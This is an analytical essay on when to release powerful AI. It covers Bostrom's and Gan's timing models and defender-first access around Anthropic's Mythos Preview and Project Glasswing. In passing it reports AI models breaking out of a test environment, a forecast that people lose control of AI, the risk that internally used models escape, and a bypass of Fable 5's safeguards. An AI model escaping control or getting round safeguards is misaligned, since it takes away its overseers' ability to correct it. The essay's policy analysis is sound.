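*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. It takes the person-affecting view, counting only people alive today, and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will, and waiting for a more skilled surgeon is also risky.

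His simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would develop medicine that gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

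(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the new medicine gave people 60 more years instead, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

### Waiting for the risk to fall

Bostrom then lets people choose a launch date. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying of other causes until the launch. His formula for the best date is equivalent to launching once the risk has fallen to

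p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast the risk falls. For a fall of 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Then p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. Launching today gives people an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting gives them 910, even though about a fifth of them die during the wait.

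| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, starting from a 50% risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

An earlier launch is better when the risk falls either very slowly or very quickly. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers a 50% risk only to 49.5%, while 2.5% of the people who hoped to benefit die. If it falls by 90% a year, most of the danger is gone within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits are justified at rates in between, when the risk falls fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but still takes years to become small.

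The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Its annual death rate of 2.5% would mean more than 200 million deaths a year among 8.3 billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75%. The real rate is lower because most people are still far from old age, and it will rise as they get older. If it stayed at 0.75%, the best wait in the worked case would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. With a realistic, rising rate, it would fall somewhere between the two.

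### Binder's rule

Bostrom credits Damon Binder (2021) with a simpler rule, which is to wait until the proportional growth rate of the chance that a launch succeeds has fallen to the background hazard. The background hazard is the yearly chance of losing everything while waiting.

In the worked case, the first year of research raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%. This is above the hazard of 2.5%, so waiting is worthwhile. When the risk has fallen to 19%, the chance of success is 81% and growing by only about 2.5% a year, roughly equal to the hazard, so it is time to launch. The rule gives a wait of 9.1 years, slightly shorter than Bostrom's answer because the rule leaves out the value of the years people live before the launch.

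The right hazard depends on what the assessor wants to protect. It is the chance that a person dies if the assessor counts only people alive today, and the chance that something other than AI wipes everyone out if the assessor mainly wants humanity to survive. If the chance of such an extinction is 0.1% a year, the same rule gives a wait of about 38 years and a launch at a risk of just under 1%. The choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views therefore changes the wait by nearly three decades, even when assessors agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research progresses.

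### Discounting and a better life

Discounting delays the launch if life afterwards is longer but no better. At a discount rate of 3%, 1,400 more years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 more years are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes people's remaining lives worth less than twice as much, instead of 35 times as much, so they have less reason to risk them. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

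A large enough improvement in quality of life reverses this effect, because people who discount the future would rather launch sooner than wait for a much better life. The table uses the same example, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Life after a successful launch | Best wait without discounting | Best wait at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
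| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

Assuming an even better life after launch has little further effect on the best wait. At a 3% discount rate, the wait stays above 3.5 years however good that life would be, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Bostrom also allows for people who value each additional year less the more years they already have. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Including this preference makes the best waits longer, but with the parameter values he takes from health economics, it does not change the overall pattern.

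### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns.

For example, suppose a finished system has a 20% risk of catastrophe. A year of work would halve the risk, but after that it would fall by only 2% a year. With Bostrom's death rates, the best choice is to pause for exactly one year. Life expectancy is then about 1,230 years, compared with 1,120 for an immediate launch, and a longer pause would lower it.

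For this reason, Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build the system quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, it is also best to speed up the earlier work to reach the productive stage sooner. The advice depends on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes but nobody has measured.

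He also considers developers who do not know how dangerous their system is but can run a safety test, which fails with a probability equal to the system's risk. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. A system with a 95% risk nearly always fails. Developers do better by basing the launch date on the results than by fixing it in advance, for the same reason that option value can favour waiting. This works only if they are willing to delay when the tests go badly.

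The best length for a pause also depends on conditions outside the laboratory. If weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, the best pause would be shorter. It would be longer if advances in ordinary medicine slowed ageing, since more people would survive the wait.

### An argument for pausing earlier

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds that an earlier pause is often better. His model covers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes these figures as given. Other estimates of this risk are much lower, and he cites surveys of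 AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

In Bostrom's model the catastrophe can happen only at launch. Gan includes danger throughout development, from two sources. Operating a capable model is dangerous for as long as it continues, and each step to a stronger model adds a danger of its own. A pause stops the second kind but not the first. A month's pause therefore reduces the total danger when

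(knowledge gained that month) × (danger still ahead) > (danger of that month's waiting)

Waiting is clearly worthwhile at the start of the period, because a month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8% of all later danger and the early models are not very dangerous to keep running. By about month 16, waiting is no longer worthwhile, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little development left that new knowledge could make safer.

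A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting the pause later is clearly better only if safety research both becomes much more productive as models improve and produces early knowledge that loses much of its value for later models. If research becomes three times as productive and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start is just after month nine. A pause starting then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

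Gan and Bostrom therefore disagree partly about when catastrophe can happen. If it can happen only at launch, people lose nothing by learning late, as long as they learn before then, but if it can happen during development, learning early protects more of the process. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in the summer of 2026 are some evidence for Gan's assumption that it can happen during development, although that incident was far from a catastrophe. The value of an early pause depends largely on how well safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next, which is still an open question.

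A pause without useful safety research can do harm. Gan examines a rule that slows development by limiting the share of computing power a company may spend on making models more capable. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models.

Since nobody knows how productive safety research is, a regulator may be unable to guarantee both low danger and a short delay. Gan limits the danger to about 5% a month and the delay to 12 months, and shows that no plan can guarantee both unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as his central estimate. At 69%, he finds a plan that works, in which the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then develops at the original pace while putting its spare computing power into more safety research. Under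 this plan, there is an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. The central estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so these percentages illustrate the problem and do not predict the results of a real pause.

### How much danger greater wealth can justify

Bostrom's high limits come mostly from longer lives. Models in which AI only makes people richer usually justify much less danger.

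*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) models an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. Waiting does not make the AI safer in this model, so people choose how long to use it before switching it off. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, so they should not use it at all.

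As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with extra consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on η, the Ramsey rule's measure of how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have taken a one-in-three risk of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

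Growiec and Prettner also leave out any benefit from waiting. Besides a risk of immediate extinction, they consider AI that brings growth of 30% a year but certain extinction at a known date. With a pure time preference of 3%, their ideal planner would accept this if extinction came at least 42 years later when η is 1, or at least 196 years later when η is 1.5. A planner who accepts certain extinction on any date discounts future people very heavily, which is a good reason not to use such a rate for this question. They conclude that the world should invest much more in AI safety, but they do not model how quickly that investment would reduce the risk, so their results cannot show how long a pause should last.

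Jones finds an exception to the cautious results. If AI also reduces death rates, people may accept a large risk of extinction even when η is 2 or more, because extra years of life, unlike extra dollars, keep their value as people get richer. This supports Bostrom's reasoning if superintelligence would extend life enormously. If it mainly made people richer, Jones's lower figures would be the better guide.

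### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Even a modest concern for later generations changes his results. In the worked case, if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to almost 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%.

Bostrom replies that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of morality and thinks its consequences are worth working out separately. He points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. This is a reasonable defence of studying the view, but it gives a developer no reason to act on the view alone, since many people clearly care whether humanity continues.

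The assumed life extension matters almost as much. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the best wait in the worked case would be about 19.5 years. Bostrom thinks 1,400 years is conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But the figure is a guess about medicine that does not exist, and he assumes everyone would receive it. Other research might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom includes scenarios in which death rates fall before the launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so his main results may exaggerate how much people lose by waiting.

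Another objection is that the model counts a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% going on to live 1,400 years. This follows from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill about eight billion people so that 250 million could live much longer. Yet anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer that plan to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

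Bostrom answers that his simplest model shows only which choice gives a higher life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, since it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He adds that deliberately killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology develop, even if everyone's chances are the same. Killing a random group would also produce very unequal results. These are good reasons to reject the comparison with killing, but they don't fully remove the problem, because launching can still be the better choice in his more detailed models when the risk is high, such as 32% when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year.

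In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He expects that an average person would reject a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. He thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

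Bostrom suggests that people's concern for their children and grandchildren favours a later launch, that concern for their parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, and that the two roughly cancel out. That doesn't answer the point about consent. A surgeon isn't entitled to operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy, and anyone who launched superintelligence would expose other people to the risk too.

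Häggström also objects that Bostrom can claim he only explored the consequences of one moral view, even though readers may take the paper as a case for speeding up AI. Bostrom does acknowledge in the paper that nobody fully controls the timing and that his models do not, by themselves, support any policy. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, a pause that comes too early could make people less willing to accept a later, more useful one, research could move to less careful developers, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading developer spending part of its lead on extra safety work, because competitors will eventually catch up and end the pause.

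Both men have a point. The paper states its limits, but a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison and the 97% figure will draw a much stronger conclusion than the models support.

### Applying the models to one release

Binder's rule is still useful for an ordinary release if the assessor replaces death rates with the model's benefits and harms. The developer should wait another month only if doing so would prevent more harm than the benefit lost. The example model adds $2.4 billion a year to what existing models provide, so a month's delay costs about $0.2 billion. Suppose releasing it today would cause $1 billion of expected damage, and each month of work on the safeguards would remove 30% of the remaining damage. The first month would prevent $0.3 billion of damage and the second $0.21 billion, so both are worthwhile. The third would prevent only about $0.15 billion, so the developer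 should release the model after two months.

An earlier release is again better if progress is either slow or fast. If the work removed only 15% of the damage each month, waiting even one month would not be worthwhile. If it removed 90%, waiting one month would be enough.

A delay also has to include work that reduces the danger. In Bostrom's model the risk falls steadily with time, but a company does not make a finished model safer just by keeping it on its computers. When Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026, it tied the pause to improving its misuse classifiers, so outsiders can at least ask whether the classifiers got better. Gan's warning about the danger of waiting also applies, because a model that staff keep using internally can still escape or be stolen.

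The very high risks that Bostrom finds acceptable do not carry over to a single release, because they depend on a benefit that no single release offers. About 31 million people die in six months, and the superintelligence Bostrom considers might save most of them. A medical model that prevented one death in 10,000 would save about 3,100 people in the same period, and fewer if existing models could do some of that work. Saving 3,100 people would not justify even a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone alive, which amounts to 83,000 expected deaths.

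The launch Bostrom analyzes is also a single, permanent event that either kills everyone or removes most other dangers. A developer can release an ordinary model in stages or withdraw hosted access to it, and will face the same decision again with the next model a few months later. It therefore rarely has to choose one date for everyone, and can give some people access while work on the safeguards continues.

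## Giving defenders access before everyone else

A developer can give selected defenders access to a model while still preparing the safeguards for general release. Maintainers can then find and repair flaws while most attackers have weaker tools. This early access achieves little unless defenders put working protections in place before attackers get a comparable tool.

### Disclosure deadlines and adaptation buffers

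Security researchers already use a similar delay for single flaws. They usually tell the program's maker about a flaw privately and publish the details later. Publishing at once would let attackers use the flaw before a fix exists, while permanent secrecy would give the maker little reason to hurry. In a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu, a coordinator sets a deadline for publication and the maker decides when to release its fix. The best deadline in the model is long enough for the maker to write the fix but short enough to make it start. The industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with another 30.

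*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) lists three conditions for defenders to keep a head start on attackers when someone finds a software flaw. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the company must repair it before attackers find it, and users must install the repair before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI makes all three harder to meet. Anyone with a good enough model can find the same flaw cheaply, and the time needed to turn a published repair into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Giving defenders the model first is a way to restore their head start.

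Earlier research on disclosure, which Landolt and colleagues review, gives reasons not to judge an early-access window by the number of flaws defenders find during it. In 2005, Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software substantially better. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal stressed that a repair protects only the people who install it, while publishing it helps attackers locate the flaw.

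A defender-first window takes up part of what Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls an adaptation buffer, the longer period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. The buffer ends because the cost of matching any fixed level of capability keeps falling, even though the best models cost more to train each year. Toner therefore expects that any attempt to keep such a capability from criminals forever will become more intrusive and less effective. She would accept a limited delay, provided people use it to prepare.

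Much of this preparation does not require access to the model. Governments can train the operators of power grids and water systems, or plan how to recover from a large attack. They can prepare for biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner notes that a good forecast lengthens the buffer as much as a delay does, because people can start preparing earlier. She allows that the buffer may still be too short, since a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and critical infrastructure may be very hard to overhaul. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control.

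### The chance that protection comes in time

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender deploys protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate μ (mu), so they take 1/μ years on average. Attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ (tau) years. The chance is then

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

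The first part is the chance that the defender would finish before the attackers if the window never ended. The second is the chance that either the defender or an attacker finishes before the public release. For a large group of defenders, the formula gives the share expected to be protected in time.

Suppose defenders take six months on average and attackers take a year, so μ is 2 and λ is 1. The table compares this case with faster defenders and with faster attackers.

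| Length of window | Defenders take 6 months, attackers 12 | Defenders take 3 months, attackers 12 | Defenders take 6 months, attackers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 57% | 26% |
| 6 months | 52% | 73% | 32% |
| 1 year | 63% | 79% | 33% |
| No end | 67% | 80% | 33% |

Doubling a six-month window raises the chance of success from 52% to 63%. Doubling the speed of deployment instead raises it to 73%, more than an endless window would at the old speed. A longer window gives slow defenders more time, but attackers may already have beaten them. In Commey's most extreme example, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it forever would add almost nothing.

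A developer that wants to protect more people may do better to pay engineers to test and install repairs than to extend early access by months. Commey also recommends tying the early-access period to milestones, such as tested repairs or the number of important open-source components covered, because a date alone does not show that anyone is safer.

The best length also depends on the cost of delay, which is about $0.2 billion a month for the example model. Suppose that protecting every defender of the model's targets in time would be worth $5 billion. The developer should extend the window until the protection added by another month would be worth less than the delay would cost. At the rates in the first column, the best window is 5.7 months. If attackers took only three months to find a substitute, it would be 2.9 months. If delay cost half as much, perhaps because the selected defenders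 already receive much of the model's benefit, the best window at the first column's rates would be 8.5 months.

The formula leaves out the benefit of late repairs, although a repair that arrives a week after attackers get a substitute still prevents later attacks. It also leaves out repairs that don't work and partners who leak their access. In a fuller analysis, Commey compared four options: a window followed by open weights, controlled access, and two kinds of immediate open-weight release. The window was best in 31% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and immediate open weights with safeguards were best in 44%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities, but they show that a window is not automatically the safest compromise.

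### A game between developer, defenders and attackers

Landolt and colleagues model the same decision as a game. The developer moves first and chooses between releasing the model to everyone, giving it to defenders some weeks early, and withholding it from everyone. Defenders and attackers then compete over a few software flaws for 48 weeks. Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and publish a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, and they can skip the search by working backwards from a published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

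Nobody has measured these chances, so the researchers asked a panel of five simulated experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1 in different professional roles. The panel read benchmark results and estimated, for example, that an attacker would have a 26% chance each week of completing an exploit for a known flaw with Mythos Preview, compared with 14% with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

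A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. We can convert the panel's estimates into average times in the same way and add them up for a single flaw, if we leave aside attacks based on published fixes.

| Who has which model | Attackers have an exploit | Defenders publish a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
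| Only defenders have Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When attackers and defenders both have the better model, both get faster, but the attackers' lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defenders have it, they usually finish first.

The full game gives the same pattern. Defender welfare in the game is roughly the damage done, counted as a negative number, where one unit is a week of attacks on a flaw that no user has repaired. When both sides have Mythos Preview, welfare is −13.22, hardly better than the −13.79 when both have GPT-4o, a much weaker model. It rises to −9.47 if defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers still have Opus 4.6. A temporary period of defender-only access captures most of this gain. The best length is 24 weeks, which improves welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release.

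The 168-day figure is much less certain than it looks. It assumes a penalty of 0.05 units for each week of delay, which the researchers chose from the range of values where neither immediate release nor the longest delay is best. It also assumes two flaws, and with only one, the best window is about 12 weeks. The conclusion that some kind of window is best is more robust. When the researchers varied the panel's estimates within the spread of its answers, a window was still the best choice for Mythos Preview 95% of the time. However, the panel was one language model playing five roles, not five independent experts, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

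The game's most serious omission is the possibility that attackers obtain a substitute for the model. Instead, they stay one generation behind until the developer releases it, however long that takes. If substitutes arrived at a rate of 1.85 a year, in line with the recent lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity, there would be a 57% chance of one arriving before day 168. The protective gap would then close early while the downsides of delay continued. The game also assumes that defenders can see how far the attackers have got, which helps the defenders, and that the public version has no safeguards, which makes immediate release look worse than it might be.

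Landolt and colleagues also found that writing and testing repairs affected the defenders' welfare more than any other ability they tested, including finding flaws. This agrees with Commey's result that the speed of deployment can matter more than the length of the window.

### The release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the company's programme for defenders, gives the reasons. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and similar capabilities would soon spread to developers who might be less careful. Anthropic still needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it wanted defenders to use the model in the meantime.

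Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

By then the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers fixed both before Anthropic described them.

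The best-documented result comes from Mozilla, which used an early version of the model on its Firefox browser. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's account that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*), so the model's advantage was in speed and quantity.

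Rivals caught up quickly on some tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10 (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

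Later results put Mythos Preview further ahead. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done. Neither network had active defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well models exploit flaws. It placed the version that partners received about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. GPT-5.5 was therefore only a partial substitute, and OpenAI could still monitor its users.

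On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

A week later, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it came with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic gave its existing partners Claude Mythos 5, which AWS (2026) describes as the same model without those safety classifiers. Before the public release, Anthropic had limited such models to selected partners for nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues allow the same amount of time, on average, for users to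 install a repair, so even a repair published on the first day would only just have reached everyone.

Three days after the release, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, and they stayed offline for 19 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the export-control order behind the shutdown barred only foreign nationals from using them.

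Defenders kept their advantage when Fable 5 became public because they could apply for versions with fewer restrictions. Trusted-access programmes verify a person's identity or work, then relax some safeguards. In October, Anthropic expanded its programme to three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. OpenAI offers approved defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for security work, and favours wider distribution than Anthropic did at first. These programmes preserve defenders' advantage over attackers after a public release only while the public safeguards hold and no equally good unrestricted model is available.

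### Whether defenders used the time

Partners found flaws much faster than before. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (22 May 2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. These are Anthropic's figures, but public records also show a sharp rise. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

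Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published its progress as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
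| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws known to have a repair | 75 |

The last figure came only six weeks after the launch, and Anthropic expected more repairs within the usual 90 days. It also thought it had missed some repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But several maintainers were overwhelmed, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

Companies that controlled their own code repaired flaws faster than projects that relied on volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own software without coordinating with volunteers. This suggests that a shortage of people to check and repair flaws often slowed defenders more than a lack of access to the best model.

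Five months into the programme, the open-source backlog was still large. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws. The company had 26,153 findings, but the ledger contained only 2,736 and listed 202 as repaired. Garrity calculates that the repairs are 0.8% of all findings. That percentage is too harsh a measure of the defenders' work, because most of the findings were unchecked suspicions. The repairs are about 9% of the roughly 2,300 reports that maintainers had received and Anthropic had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, or about 18%, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts.

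Even using the higher count, the repair rate is only about 0.5 a year, assuming maintainers had all the reports from the beginning. If substitutes arrive at a rate of 1.85 a year, Commey's formula gives a one-year window a 19% chance of protecting a given project in time. The true repair rate is probably higher because many reports were recent, but published repairs also take time to reach users. The rate was clearly much higher for Firefox. An assessor should therefore estimate deployment separately for each group of defenders, because an average across Mozilla and overworked volunteers would be inaccurate for both.

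The quality of the findings was also uneven. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The model reported five flaws in curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Maintainers had already fixed another 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, because someone else had found them independently or removed them by chance while they sat in the queue. The longer a serious flaw waits there, the more likely an attacker is to find it too.

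The early-access window clearly led to some repairs, but we don't know how many attacks it prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview publicly in April or kept it internal. Some of the flaws might have been found without the new model, since the programme also greatly increased spending on the search. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the better model from that of the extra money, and it thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were in exploiting flaws and raising fewer false alarms.

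The lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's public release is weak evidence that the restrictions on Mythos Preview were unnecessary, as sceptics have argued. GPT-5.5 was less capable at exploiting flaws, and some important software had already been fixed. The lack of a disaster is equally weak evidence that giving defenders early access worked.

The staggered expansion allows a better comparison, because about 50 organisations had access in April and about 150 more waited roughly eight weeks. Researchers could estimate what early access added by comparing how many serious flaws each group repaired in those eight weeks and how many successful attacks each later suffered. They would have to account for Anthropic not choosing the groups at random. A future programme could produce much stronger evidence, with few drawbacks, by admitting equally suitable applicants in random order.

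### Objections to giving defenders priority

Selective access favours organisations that are already strong. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that the first partners were mostly large American firms, while hospitals, utilities and ports often have old systems and few security staff. Starting with the large firms is reasonable because one repair to a widely used operating system can protect millions of people who never had access to the model. But such repairs don't fix software that only one hospital uses, or mistakes in how a utility has set up its network. The June expansion reduced this problem but did not solve it, since Anthropic had about 200 partners by then and expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

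Outsiders also find it harder to check a developer's claims about a model they cannot use, and Anthropic benefits if people believe its model is exceptionally powerful. Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that the company expected people to trust it without details. Withholding the details of an unrepaired flaw is normal, since publishing them would help attackers. For many flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the flaw's description. Once the description is published, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had written it by the date it gave, but not that the flaw is serious. Independent tests are more useful, and the AI Security Institute's results confirmed a large advance. A developer could also let an outside auditor inspect a random sample of the unpublished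 flaws and report how many are real.

Developers also learn less about a model when they restrict access to it. In April, Boaz Barak of OpenAI argued that they learn much more from general use, and that keeping models for internal use is itself risky. He urged Anthropic to release Mythos publicly, even in a version that refused too many security requests or passed risky ones to a weaker model. His proposal would have given ordinary users most of the benefit while limiting what attackers could do.

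Whether an immediate release would have been better depends on how good the safeguards were in April. As late as 22 May, Anthropic thought that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model of this kind. If that was right, releasing the model in April would have exposed thousands of unrepaired flaws to anyone who could get around its refusals. Yet only 18 days later, Anthropic did roughly what Barak had suggested when it released Fable 5. The government's order came three days after that release, and Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass its protections. The bypass supports Anthropic's earlier caution, but it may also support Barak if public use revealed the weakness, since about 50 cooperative partners would have had little reason to look for it.

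Finally, defenders may waste the time they gain. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a lockdown during a pandemic, which helps only if people use the delay to develop and distribute vaccines. They recommend deciding which defenders need help first, turning general models into tools that fit a hospital or water company, and sending engineers to install them. The American programme UPGRADE is spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and repair security flaws in hospital systems, and tests them on digital copies of those systems. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, giving companies a reason to build them for customers with little money.

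The early record of Glasswing supports this objection. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in model credits as it gave in cash to open-source security organisations, although defenders mostly lacked people to check the model's findings and repair the flaws. It has since said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards repairing them. But a hospital cannot hire and train a security team in the nine weeks Anthropic's partners had, and some of the work Ee and Kraprayoon propose would take years. Before the window opens, the developer of the example model should therefore choose its partners, agree on how they will handle reports and pay for extra maintainers. If it cannot do that for a particular group, a longer window is unlikely to protect that group, and the developer should not count this as a benefit of delay.

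## Estimating how other developers will respond

A release can change what rival developers build, when they launch it and how carefully they test it. These effects are hard to estimate because companies rarely publish their schedules or explain why they changed them.

### What a release changes for rivals

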